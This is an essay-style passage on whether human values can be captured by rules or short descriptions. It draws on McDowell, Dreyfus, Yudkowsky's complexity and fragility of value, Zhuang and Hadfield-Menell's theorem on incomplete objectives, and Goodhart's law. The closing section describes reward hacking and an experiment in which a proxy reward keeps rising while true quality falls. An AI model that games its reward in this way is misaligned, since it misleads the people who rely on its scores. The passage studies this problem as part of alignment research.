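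If someone could write down what the good person knows, each right decision could be deduced from a general premise about how people should behave and a particular premise describing the situation. McDowell finds it quite implausible that any reasonably adult moral outlook fits this pattern. However subtle the code, its author would meet cases where applying it mechanically seemed wrong, even without having changed their mind.

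McDowell claims that for every code R there is some case c that R gets wrong (∀R ∃c). It follows directly that no code gets every case right, so his argument avoids the logical gap that weakened the regress of rules. Its weak point is the premise, because he cites Aristotle's remark that the best generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part but does not prove that every possible code must fail.

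McDowell instead gives a reason not to resist the premise. People tend to assume that anyone who acts consistently must be following some principle, even if they cannot state it. In an example of Wittgenstein's, a pupil who has learned to add 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008. The pupil's answers up to 1000 fit both a correct understanding of the instruction and this strange continuation. He therefore argues that even in arithmetic, we should not picture understanding as a mechanism inside the pupil that guarantees the right answers. If consistency does not depend on such a mechanism even where a formula exists, the absence of a formula for kindness does not show that kind people are inconsistent.

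McDowell argues against codes, meaning sets of principles from which someone could deduce what to do. His argument therefore counts against explicit rules and short statements, but not against a learned encoding of a kind person's sensitivity. Wittgenstein's example of the pupil still gives reason for caution about learned encodings, because a network that matched everything a kind person had done so far might act differently from that person in new cases.

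### Do good people act on reasons?

Dreyfus and McDowell agreed that a wise person sees what a situation calls for and that no set of rules captures this. From 2005 they argued about whether that perception involves concepts and reasons. *Two Forms of Deliberation* describes the dispute and sides with McDowell.

McDowell held that reasons and concepts shape even what people do without reflecting. Dreyfus disagreed, arguing that people use them when they are learning or when something has gone wrong, and that the reasons experts give for their ordinary actions are "retroactive rationalizations". He noted that children learn how far to stand from people in a lift by copying their parents and adjusting, not from rules. He also noted that athletes who start paying attention to how their hand throws the ball tend to throw it worse.

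Dreyfus had some evidence that experts act without consciously following rules. He and his brother had Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, add up numbers that he heard as beeps, about one a second, while playing a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. Kaplan more than held his own. Dreyfus also described a study of Air Force instructors who taught new pilots to scan their instruments in a fixed order. The instructors believed that they followed this order themselves, but psychologists tracked their eyes and found that they did not. These findings are good evidence that experts often misdescribe what they do and need little conscious analysis. They do not show that experts act without reasons, since a person can act for a reason without thinking about it at the time.

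*Two Forms of Deliberation* finds the same gap in the athlete example. Reflection sometimes spoils a skilled action, but this does not show that all skilled actions lack concepts. Dreyfus also seems to assume that having a reason means applying a general rule from a detached position. But if someone explains that they changed the subject because "he was about to cry", they are giving a reason, not a rule. It can be the true explanation even if they only put it into words afterwards.

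The dispute affects whom people can hold responsible. Aristotle thought a craftsman's work counts as well made if it turns out well, but an act counts as just only if the person knows what they are doing and chooses it for its own sake. Dreyfus and Dreyfus reject this second condition. They accept the "disturbing fact" that people may be responsible for actions they did not intend, and say we can recognise courage only from someone's spontaneous responses in many situations. *Two Forms of Deliberation* replies that if reasons cannot influence a person's habits, it is hard to see how anyone could be accountable for bad ones. McDowell's view seems more convincing, since we do expect people to be able to examine their habits and apologise for them.

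Coeckelbergh attributes to Dreyfus the strong view that experts use no rules at all when exercising their expertise. He distinguishes this from a weaker view, that experts use both rules and implicit knowledge as the situation requires. The weaker view fits the evidence at least as well, and it is enough to refute the idea that expertise is just a set of rules.

On McDowell's view, people can put their reasons into words case by case, though nobody could collect these reasons into a code. Dreyfus doubted even the case-by-case explanations, which may be inventions on his view. But he did not think the underlying distinctions were beyond language in principle. He said surgeons must have thousands of ways of cutting but names for perhaps four or five, and he called the rest "just in fact not named".

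### Values as shared practice

Dreyfus located values in the customs of a community, which he and his brother call by Hegel's word *Sittlichkeit*, meaning the ethical life that people share before they theorise about it. Children enter it by imitating those around them and by learning to feel satisfaction and regret when their culture thinks it fitting. Just as somebody who enjoyed skidding might become a stunt driver but never a good driver by ordinary standards, somebody who feels no regret at hurting others does not learn to be good. Dreyfus agreed with Aristotle that growing up in a family without the right sensibility is a disadvantage, because a child who imitates unjust people becomes unjust.

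Such customs can exist without anyone having designed or even noticed them. Dreyfus was delighted to read, for example, that people cannot get off the telephone without saying "OK" at least twice. Heidegger rejected the word "value" for what matters to people in this way because he thought it turned things that already matter into objects that somebody rates.

AI researchers mostly look for values in individuals' choices. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most do not define values. The papers rely heavily on preferences, typically by asking people which of two outputs they like better. Smart and colleagues worry that this reduces complex, culturally specific ideas to binary choices. Dreyfus would presumably have agreed, since a choice between two answers records the result of a skill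 but not the correction and example through which people learned it. But the people choosing grew up in a community, so their choices may reflect much of its practice.

Phenomenology, Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty's tradition of describing experience from the inside, does not always lead to Dreyfus's conclusion. In *Aligning artificial intelligence with human values*, Han, Kelly and colleagues (2022) draw on a phenomenological theory of "material values" and on the idea of technological mediation, which concerns how tools shape the way people see and act. They conclude that a finite set of human values can be defined and adapted to the stable tasks that AI systems will perform. Dreyfus could accept that a list might name a community's values, but he would object that adapting it takes the skill that the list leaves out, and that people's lives change too much for this to be done once and for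 all. The proposal looks most promising for narrow tasks, where designers can foresee most of what will matter.

### Criticising a bad practice

If the standard for good behaviour is what a community's respected members do and approve of, it is hard to see how the community could be wrong. A well-brought-up slave owner might feel regret when he cheats another owner but none about owning people, and the other owners might admire his judgement. By the Dreyfus brothers' criteria, he seems to be an ethical expert.

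Dreyfus's main answer was that practices break down. When his interviewers raised the case of streets that people in wheelchairs could not use, he said that once enough people are unhappy with an arrangement, they stop taking it for granted and draw attention to it, and then the equipment and the rules change. The interviewers added the example of disabled people in Denver who repeatedly blocked buses by moving onto their steps until the city addressed their needs. This shows how criticism can begin without a theory, but it does not explain why the protesters were right, because the slave owner's way of life also breaks down when his slaves revolt, and he too is frustrated.

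The interviewers then asked about doctors whose training leads them to undervalue disabled people's lives. Dreyfus blamed medical schools for teaching students to weigh a life against the money and equipment it uses. He thought nurses, who live with their patients in a caring way, reached more humane conclusions. He was criticising one part of a culture from the standpoint of another, which his view allows because most communities have several sets of practices. Such criticism would not help in a community whose practices all supported the same cruelty.

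Dreyfus and Dreyfus concede in their 1991 paper that people can legitimately question whether a community's customs are just. They add that such criticism needs an independent justification, which their account of skill does not try to provide. This is a large concession, because an explicit rule such as "Disabled people have as much right to use the bus as anyone else" is valuable because people can use it even when their trained responses point the other way. Some values may therefore be better preserved in sentences than in skills, though someone still has to judge what counts as giving a person access.

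### When experts disagree

Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe what experts do when unsure. Someone torn between two responses should wait, if possible, and find out more. Someone who suspects tunnel vision should go back over how they came to see the case as they do, paying attention at each step to what they had overlooked. If that changes nothing, they should talk to people who reached a different conclusion, with each describing the situation in a way that lets the other see it as they do. Experts may still disagree because they have different pasts, so Dreyfus and Dreyfus claim only that two experts who share a Sittlichkeit should be able to understand and appreciate each other's decisions.

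This is not much help to a family whose doctors disagree about turning off a life-support machine. Dreyfus imagined a doctor who could say only that he had turned off such machines many times, had sometimes regretted it, and now just knew when to do it. Dreyfus admitted that this makes one "feel rather creepy", but he still preferred a wise old doctor to a computer or a person with a checklist.

One also has to know who the experts are. Dreyfus told his interviewers about an experiment in which people watched videos of paramedics giving CPR. Beginners could not tell who was good. Competent paramedics picked out other competent ones, who followed the same rules they did, and only experts recognised the experts. He thought that ethical experts also recognise each other, and that one cannot appeal to anything outside their judgement. But with CPR one can check afterwards whose patients lived.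 A group of self-satisfied people who admired only each other would look much like a group of moral experts, both to themselves and to outsiders. Anyone who wants to record a community's values by consulting its experts would need some other way of choosing them, and should expect their answers to differ.

### Regret as feedback

The five stages depend on learners finding out when they have gone wrong. A driver finds out when the car skids, and a chess player finds out by losing. Dreyfus said the lack of such tests in ethics bothered him until he saw that regret and satisfaction could take their place.

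Musschenga (2009), in *Moral Intuitions, Moral Expertise and Moral Reasoning*, doubts that we can justify our trust in moral intuitions this way. He discusses an experiment by Ab Dijksterhuis and colleagues in which people chose between cars. When the cars had many features, people who had spent four minutes on a distracting task chose better than people who had spent the time thinking. Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this result, but his point doesn't depend on it. The experimenters could score the choices only because people agree about what makes a car good. People don't agree about whether it is right to genetically modify animals to produce medicines, so nobody can check whether intuition did better than reasoning on that question.

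Feelings can also respond to the wrong things. Musschenga cites a study by Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt, who hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust when they read a particular word, either "take" or "often". They then condemned the acts in short stories more harshly when the word appeared. A learner whose regrets were this easy to sway could practise for years and improve very little. Musschenga thinks that moral education should train people's intuitions and also teach them to reason, partly because we expect people to be able to argue for their views. That expectation gives Habermas a reply to the Dreyfus brothers, since a chess player doesn't have to justify a move to anyone.

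Dreyfus suggested that a doctor could learn from how a patient's family felt about the decision five years later, and from how the person who got the machine instead felt after one year, but the doctor cannot hear from the patient who died. People learn well from regret when the consequences of their actions come back to them, as often happens after a tactless remark at a sickbed and in much of everyday ethics. They learn far less when the people they harmed are dead, far away, or rarely listened to.

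## Complexity: why no short description captures human values

McDowell argued that every code of conduct gets some case wrong. Yudkowsky thinks a code that gets enough cases right would have to be very long, at least for an AI that gets no chance to study people after its makers finish it.

According to Yudkowsky, the complexity of value thesis is true if no practical and morally acceptable way of building AI would let us reliably write a short goal whose pursuit would achieve enough of the value the future could contain. He does not define "enough" precisely, but suggests that a short goal might not secure even 20 per cent.

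### Measuring a description

"Short" here refers to description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that prints an object and then stops. A million alternating zeros and ones have a tiny description length, because a one-line loop prints them. So do the first million digits of π, although they look random. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the record of the tosses. For values, the object would be a procedure that works out how good any outcome is.

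Description length depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program for x in language U, and K_V(x) its length in language V. Someone can write an interpreter for V in U, which is a program that reads V programs and runs them. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest V program gives a U program for x, so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

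where c is the length of the interpreter and is the same for every x. If x has a very long description, ordinary languages will nearly agree about how long it is.

For a single object, though, the constant can be large enough to hide all of the object's complexity. Someone could invent a language in which the symbol @ means "whatever humans value". Human values would then have a one-symbol description, but the language's interpreter would be enormous. The thesis therefore makes sense only for languages designed without human values in mind, such as Python.

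English is more like the opponent's language. "Be kind" takes seven characters, but its interpreter is a person who already knows a great deal about kindness. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) made a similar complaint about people who hoped to give an AI ten commandments. He thought that commandments "only make sense if you're already a human", because people share an emotional psychology that they take for granted when they talk to each other. Dreyfus's point about the background is similar, but it concerns skills and customs rather than evolved emotions.

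### Goods that do not reduce to each other

Yudkowsky's first piece of evidence is Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures value for their own sake. The list includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, fairness, freedom, and "adventure and novelty", and it ends with "etc."

The list of human values would be shorter if, for example, we valued freedom only because free people are happier. Yudkowsky tests this by looking for other ways to produce the happiness. An AI that could change the world only slightly might well give people more freedom to make them happier. A very powerful AI that cared only about happiness would have better methods, such as keeping an enormous number of brains permanently at their happiest. Anyone who thinks this future lacks something values freedom apart from the happiness it brings. A committed hedonist could reply that it lacks nothing,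 and Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can establish the thesis definitely without first settling what makes a value correct.

The list is not long, but each word on it needs explaining. Suppose a user asks an AI for worthwhile happiness, and it proposes to fill the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. When the user objects, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. The user explains that people want their friends to be real, and the AI asks what makes a friendship good. The AI could not have worked out any of the user's answers from the earlier ones.

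Finding out the truth seems to be different. Natural selection shaped people to find fruit trees and avoid poisonous snakes, and the same abilities later let them work out how the planets move. Yudkowsky thinks this is because good reasoning has a simple core, which is to prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. He thinks values have no such core. If they did, an AI that behaved well on a varied set of moral problems would probably have found it, and would behave well on new problems too. Without one, the AI might go wrong on the next problem, like Wittgenstein's pupil after 1000.

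People have nevertheless proposed principles to cover the whole list. Bentham proposed pleasure, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed compressing what we perceive into shorter descriptions. Yudkowsky's general reason for expecting such proposals to fail is that most strings of bits have no short description. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ programs of n − k bits or fewer, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ⁻¹ has a program at least k bits shorter than itself. He writes that fewer than 1 in 1024 strings of 1000 bytes will shrink to 990 bytes, which is true, but the fraction is far smaller than that. Ten bytes are 80 bits, so it is below 1 in 2⁷⁹, or about 1 in 600 billion trillion.

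But this counting argument applies to strings picked at random, and human values did not arise that way. By the same reasoning, we would not expect a short program to generate the digits of π, yet one does. Yudkowsky therefore needs some reason to think that whatever produced human values did not give them a simple pattern.

### One process, many drives

Yudkowsky's reason comes from evolution. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, which is a very simple criterion. In his 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, he asks why selection did not produce people who want only to leave more copies of their genes. Such people are possible in principle. They would not need a separate desire to eat, because they would know that people who starve have no children.

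Evolution could not easily have given humans the single goal of genetic fitness, partly because nobody had an explicit concept of it before the twentieth century. Animals had also been learning from rewards for millions of years before any of them could plan far ahead. An animal in autumn cannot work out that eating fruit now will help it survive the winter and mate in the spring, but fruit can taste good to it. When our ancestors began to plan, the easiest genetic change was one that let them plan how to get the rewards they already had. Replacing all those rewards with a single goal would have taken many coordinated changes at once, and natural selection works in small steps.

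People want sweetness, sex, status, company, music and the answers to puzzles, even when these things do nothing to spread their genes. Yudkowsky calls these desires "a thousand shards of desire". Contraception is obvious evidence that people do not simply want to reproduce. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* also describes an offer to kill you now and use your atoms to spread your genes as efficiently as possible, which few people would accept.

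Evolution explains well why human wants are so varied, but not how many of them are values. People would happily lose some of what evolution gave them, such as a quick temper, and someone might decide on reflection that only a few of their wants matter. Yudkowsky's numbers are also guesses. In 2004 he wrote that human psychology has hundreds of drives, and imagined an AI that copied ten of them and ignored numbers 11 to 245. Such an AI might protect people from harm but take away their liberty.

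### Rescuing one's mother

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, another essay from 2007, Yudkowsky imagines someone in a wheelchair whose elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The person has an Outcome Pump, a device with a small time machine inside that resets time until a suitable outcome occurs. The user sets the chance of a reset for each outcome. If that chance is 99 per cent for heads and 1 per cent for tails, a fair coin comes up tails 99 times in 100. In general, an outcome with ordinary probability p and reset probability r ends up with a probability proportional to p(1 − r).

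Because the pump doesn't understand English, the user holds up a photograph to identify the mother and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air, away from the centre.

The user could add that the building must not explode. The mother might then fall out of an upstairs window and break her neck. If the wish also requires her to be alive, she may come out with terrible burns. If it requires her to be unhurt, a giant purple monster may seize her and leave her traumatised. If she must also be calm, a wormhole might drop her on a desert island, far from everyone she knows. If she must be back with her family, the dog might die while fetching a fireman. Saving her would be worth the dog's life, but the wish includes nothing about how much a dog's life is worth.

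The first clauses added to the wish forbid events, and later ones name things the user values, such as health and company. The user then has to say how much of one good to give up for another. Yudkowsky asks whether rescuing the mother would be worth the lives of one or two convicted murderers, or the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue, and whether it would matter if she had only eighteen months to live. For 20 goods with fixed weights, 19 exchange rates are enough, but if the value of each good depends on how much there is of each of the others, there are 190 pairs to consider.

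Yudkowsky compares this patching to teaching a machine arithmetic one sum at a time. The user enters that fifteen plus fifteen is thirty, then that fifteen plus sixteen is thirty-one, and never finishes. But this comparison also shows a gap in the argument, because the list of sums is endless while a program for addition is a few lines long. Endless patching is a sign that the user is recording the results of a judgement instead of the procedure behind it, and that procedure could still be short. The evidence that it is long has to come from the variety of human drives and the failure to reduce Frankena's list.

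The pump is also less dangerous than the story suggests if the user makes a milder wish. Suppose a fire crew has a 1 in 100 chance of saving the mother, and an explosion that throws her clear has a 1 in 100,000 chance. The explosion becomes the likelier result only if the user's settings weight it more than a thousand times as heavily as the rescue. With a mild wish, ordinary events still decide whatever the user leaves unspecified, and those events include the efforts of firefighters who care whether she lives.

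Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He adds that this morality is finite, because a finite brain makes all the judgements. His argument is therefore about how much a description of human values must include. It allows a complete description, and he thinks a human brain already contains one. In 2024 he added a note saying that the story is about how much an AI would have to value, and that he never doubted a superintelligence could predict what people value.

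### Shared mental design

A description of one brain might describe only one person's values. To speak of human values in general, Yudkowsky assumes that people share most of their mental design, an assumption he defends in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008). Complicated biological machinery depends on many genes working together. Suppose some piece of it needs six genes, each present in a tenth of the population. Only one person in a million (0.1⁶) would have all six, so the genes would hardly ever be useful and selection would barely favour them. Each gene must therefore become nearly universal before others that depend on it can spread. As a result, members of a species can differ in small ways, such as how smooth a bird's feathers are, but they share complex machinery such as wings.

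He thinks the same is true of brains, and points to the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals, which includes jokes, stories, promises and sexual jealousy. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides had made the genetic argument earlier, in *On Universality and Uniqueness*, to explain how human nature could be universal when everyone's genes are different.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought he had overstated the argument. If a fifth of the population has one gene, another gene that depends on it still gets a fifth of the benefit, which may be enough for it to spread. Some genes are useful only while they are rare, so several types of people can coexist. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010) describes the view of Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending that minor adaptations can spread quickly and have powerful effects. But even they accept that there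 has probably been too little time for complex new adaptations to evolve.

People are plausibly very similar to each other compared with an arbitrary AI. This similarity is less helpful for settling disagreements between people, because both sides share it. The same mental machinery can also lead to different values, just as children with the same gift for language grow up speaking Finnish or Swahili.

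### Pointing at people

If people carry the long description in their heads, an AI could get it from them. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is based on this idea. The AI would work out what people would want under better conditions, so its makers would not have to list any values. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later and plainer account, describes these conditions as knowing everything the AI knew, being able to think as fast as it did and consider all the arguments, and having perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. The AI would act on people's wishes under these conditions only as far as most people's wishes agreed.

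In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition is to have box B. In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, though he believes hatred is never a reason to kill. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky also wanted the proposed system to replace itself with something people did want, or shut down, if they would not want their extrapolated wishes to govern them.

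The proposal takes only a few sentences because it says where to find human values without describing them. Similarly, "the third book on the top shelf" identifies a book of any length in seven words, but it is useless to anyone who can't get to the shelf. In mathematical terms, K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x, and K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y. If x is human values and y is a complete record of people's brains, K(x | y) may be small even though K(x) is large, because y contains nearly all the information needed to specify x. The thesis is about an AI that cannot observe humans and so does not have y.

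A short description of human values might exist even without y. Yudkowsky imagines a simple computer, with perhaps a hundred internal states, that re-runs evolution until one of a hundred billion intelligent species turns out to be similar to us. He excludes this because it would take an absurd amount of computation and would mean creating and discarding all the other species. The thesis is therefore about the shortest description that anyone could feasibly and ethically use, which is not quite description length as mathematicians define it.

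Pointing an AI at people's wishes is also harder than it looks, because someone has to define "person" and "wish", and the AI has to distinguish Fred's goals from his mistakes. When Fred opens box A and finds it empty, he may have wanted a diamond and guessed wrong, or wanted an empty box and guessed right. Most people could tell at once from his face, but only because they know a great deal about people. Yudkowsky thought it hopeless to write the extrapolation as an ordinary program, and expected that a generally intelligent AI would have to learn it.

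A language model makes the pointer easier to write. *Alignment*, an online discussion from 2024, considers telling a model to do what the user would have wanted. This instruction can be short because the model learned English from human writing, and so already has much of the interpreter needed to understand it. One reply calls the instruction a one-person version of coherent extrapolated volition, and notes that it does not solve the technical problem of getting a system to pursue the goal.

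### Complex values and simple futures

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on LessWrong, accepted that human values are complex but questioned what follows from this. A rich and varied future need not come from complicated values, nor a dull one from simple values. A few laws of physics produce weather and forests, and someone who cared only about variety might want a future more elaborate than anything on Earth.

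Complicated values can also favour a simple future. Dai imagined an alien with all the values of a typical human plus an overwhelming wish to fill the universe with matter that feels intense pleasure. As long as this was impossible, the alien would behave much like anyone else. If it passed its values on to a superintelligent AI, the universe would become very monotonous.

People might be somewhat like the alien. Most of our desires seem to have a limit. A person who owned a galaxy, for example, would not want a billion times as many friends. If more resources keep adding value for only a few of the things we care about, an AI that valued just those few might achieve almost everything we want, and its makers might be able to write those values by hand. Suppose that friendship is worth at most 100 units, and that pleasure is worth one unit for each unit of resources. With a billion units of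 resources, leaving out friendship loses about one ten-millionth of the total value.

As Dai recognised, this assumes that we add the values together. If pleasure is worth having only in a life that also contains friendship, the values multiply, and leaving out friendship loses everything. Variety may work in a similar way. *The Saturation View*, from the research organisation Forethought, observes that on many theories of population ethics the best future consists almost entirely of copies of a few kinds of being, and it proposes giving weight to variety. If people do value variety like this, an AI that pursued only pleasure would miss much of what they want, even with unlimited resources.

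Dai was not sure which of our values would keep growing, and he worried that readers would use his argument to defend a favourite principle. His argument raises the possibility that we could do without most of the description of human values, though the full description would be just as long.

### How much could be innate

The genome puts a rough limit on how much of human value can be innate. It has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to encode. The total is 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. Much of the genome seems to do little. If natural selection preserves about a tenth of it, which is roughly what geneticists estimate, the limit falls to under 80 megabytes, and those have to specify the rest of the body as well as the brain.

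The limit is rough because a genome also needs an interpreter, namely an egg cell and a womb. It is also only an upper limit. A page of Python is about three kilobytes, so a description of innate values within the 80-megabyte limit could be more than 20,000 times as long as the page, or short enough to fit on it. The size of the genome therefore neither supports nor refutes the thesis.

Perhaps evolution supplied a few simple drives and a powerful ability to learn, and left the rest to upbringing. The complexity of human values would then lie mostly in culture. A child who stored one bit for every waking second until the age of twenty would accumulate about 420 million bits, or 53 megabytes, which is comparable to the useful part of the genome. The rate is an assumption, and most of what the child stored would be faces, words and facts. But some of it would be the sense of tact and distance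 that children pick up from the people around them, which varies between communities. An AI that could not observe people would have to get that sense entirely from its makers.

### Values as natural categories

Perhaps any good learner would discover human values for itself, as it would discover trees. Trees have so many features in common that anyone who sorts plants will probably group them together. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls the general idea that different learners will arrive at the same concepts the "natural abstraction hypothesis". If goodness were such a concept, an AI's makers could indicate it with a few examples.

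In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the basic values of more intelligent machines. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky objects that such a machine might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces. A photograph of a happy person is an example of both happiness and a smiling face, and nothing in it shows which one the trainers meant. *Underestimating complexity of value* suggests why people overlook this. Our brains work out how good something is and present the answer as a single quantity, so goodness feels like a simple property that a machine should be able to learn.

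The category of things people value seems more like the category of weeds than that of trees. A botanist from another planet who studied only plants would have no reason to group dandelions with bindweed. A botanist who also studied gardeners would soon find the group useful for predicting which plants they pull up. Similarly, a good learner who studied people would plausibly form a concept of what they value. This is not an objection to Yudkowsky's thesis, which is about an AI that cannot study people, but it suggests that nobody would have to write the long description by hand.

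The makers would still have to pick out the right concept. A learner that studied gardeners would know which plants they pull up and which they complain about, and the two groups would be almost the same. What people value is similarly close to what they praise and to what someone could talk them into accepting. If the learner had a million concepts, 20 bits would be enough to select one, but its makers would need a way to tell which one they had selected.

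## Fragility: what strong optimisation does to a value left out

Even if human values have a very long description, an AI's makers might not need to get all of it right. That depends on whether value is also fragile, which concerns what happens when a powerful system pursues an incomplete description. Either property could hold without the other. A library's catalogue is very long, but losing one entry hardly matters. A ten-digit telephone number takes only about 33 bits, but a caller who gets one digit wrong reaches the wrong person.

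Yudkowsky illustrates his thesis with a telephone number. Dialling nine of the ten digits correctly won't connect you to somebody who is 90 per cent similar to the person you wanted, and he thinks that getting an AI's goals 90 per cent right would not secure 90 per cent of the value either. The analogy is not evidence for the thesis. One wrong digit ruins a call because neighbouring numbers belong to unrelated people, but leaving an ingredient out of a cake can make it slightly worse, as with vanilla, or leave you with no cake at all, as with flour.

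### A future without boredom

In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, our desire not to do the same thing over and over. This mind would find the best experience it could and replay it until the end of time. Even if that experience were an evening of excellent conversation among close friends, most people would think that a universe containing only that evening, repeated for billions of years, had lost nearly everything worth having.

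Yudkowsky adds two similar cases. A mind that valued pleasant feelings, but not their connection to the world, would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience would make real discoveries, but nobody would be there to enjoy them. He is not sure that a mind without experience could make such discoveries.

Yudkowsky doesn't think every omission would be this bad, only that there is more than one value whose loss alone would be. Elsewhere he makes a stronger claim. *An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith, 2024) quotes him as saying that if you had an exact 1000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and began to mutate it, the value of the resulting future would fall off rapidly. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, also reports the researcher Katja Grace's observation that boredom, contact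 with reality and consciousness are quite specific things to leave out. Even if leaving out one of these would ruin the future, it doesn't follow that every small error in describing our values would.

Yudkowsky does not defend the wider claim in *Value is Fragile*, because he says a full defence would require him to revisit three-quarters of his blog posts. But a simple model shows how a system could destroy something merely because its objective doesn't mention it.

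### Three goods and twelve units

Suppose people value three goods and have 12 units of resources to divide between them. If the amounts are a, b and c, the true value of a division is

ln a + ln b + ln c

With logarithms, each doubling of a good adds the same value, so going from 1 unit to 2 adds as much as going from 4 to 8. The best division gives each good 4 units, for a true value of 4.16.

Suppose the designers forget the third good, c, so the system's objective is ln a + ln b. The system can always raise its score by moving resources from c to a and b. The table shows what happens in a world that starts with most of its resources in c.

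| c | a and b (each) | Objective: ln a + ln b | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.01 | 4.11 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 0.01 | 5.995 | 3.58 | −1.02 |

The incomplete objective works well at first and takes the world all the way to the best division. Going a little too far, from 4 units of c to 3, barely lowers the true value. The serious damage comes at the end, when cutting c from 1 unit to 0.01 raises the objective by only 0.17 and lowers the true value by 4.43. A system that settled for 95 per cent of its highest possible score would have stopped with c at about 1, leaving people worse off than they could have been but better off than at the start.

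If the true value were a + b + c instead, every row would come to 12, and forgetting the third good would not lower the total. Fragility therefore depends on how the goods combine and on how hard the system optimises. Some goods replace each other fairly well, as a holiday in the mountains can replace one by the sea, but no amount of music makes up for having nothing to eat. Yudkowsky's examples are plausible because variety and consciousness, like food, seem hard to replace with other goods.

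### When an omission is ruinous

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a constraint limits how much of them there can be at once. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise its score for as long as it can.

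If this process settles down, every attribute that the objective leaves out ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed room to raise one that the objective includes, and get a higher score, so the process would not have settled. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this need not be bad, because the minimum might be tolerable.

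Their main theorem gives two conditions under which every incomplete objective eventually leaves the person arbitrarily badly off. First, for any level of true value, the possible states of the world that reach it must form a compact set, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, something missing from the objective must be able to fall low enough to do serious harm.

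The example with logarithms meets both conditions. If true value were a + b + c, the compactness condition would fail, because one could keep raising a and lowering c without changing the total. Wei Dai's example of friendship and pleasure fails the condition about how far things can fall, since losing all friendship lowers value by at most 100 units. The same condition suggests a partial remedy. If a law kept c from falling below 1 unit, the true value in the table could never end up below 3.41.

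The loss from leaving out a value depends on the constraint as well as on how the goods combine. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, meaningful engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and overall value is the sum of the four. The constraint limits the sum of their squares to 100, so each further increase in any one of them uses up more of that limit than the last. If none can go below zero, the best arrangement is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Optimising only revenue and engagement would raise both to about 7.1 and reduce the other two to zero. The total would then be about 14, a loss of almost 30 per cent, even though the goods simply add up.

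The theorem also assumes that all the goods compete for the same limited resources. In practice, some goods help to produce others. A company that cared only about output would still have a reason to keep its workers healthy, at least until it could manage without them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is for the robot to keep every unmentioned attribute exactly as it found it, so that it could raise its score only by doing some good. For example, if it started with 6 units of a, 2 of b and 4 of c, it would even out a and b and raise the true value from 3.87 to 4.16. But it would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed for it, and nobody knows how to ensure this reliably.

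The other way is for the person to keep changing the objective, naming whichever attributes matter most at the time. This guarantees improvement as long as some attributes still matter more than others and the robot wastes nothing, changes the world no faster than the person can react, and does not interfere with the person's ability to change its objective. This is an important qualification to Yudkowsky's argument, because someone who could never have listed all their values beforehand might still notice that friendship had become scarce. It helps less with a system that can do irreversible damage before anyone notices.

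### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, exam results are a less reliable guide to how well a school teaches once teachers' pay depends on them. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in AI training. Early on, the answers that score highly really are better. Later, the system produces answers unlike those its designers had in mind, and superficial features determine the score.

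The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an experiment by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton that measured this. They used one model in place of human judges and trained other models to imitate its ratings. When they optimised a system against an imitation, the original model's rating of the system rose and then fell, while the imitation's rating kept rising. The true value in the table also rises and then falls.

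*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports a mathematical result about when this happens. Suppose a firm uses a test to hire from a huge pool of applicants, and each score is the applicant's true ability plus an error. If very large errors are rarer than very great ability, the firm keeps getting better hires as it raises the pass mark. If very large errors are more common, the highest scorers are mostly people with lucky errors, and raising the pass mark eventually stops helping. In the worst case, a higher pass mark gives the firm worse hires. Two measures that are equally accurate for ordinary applicants can therefore behave quite differently under strong selection.

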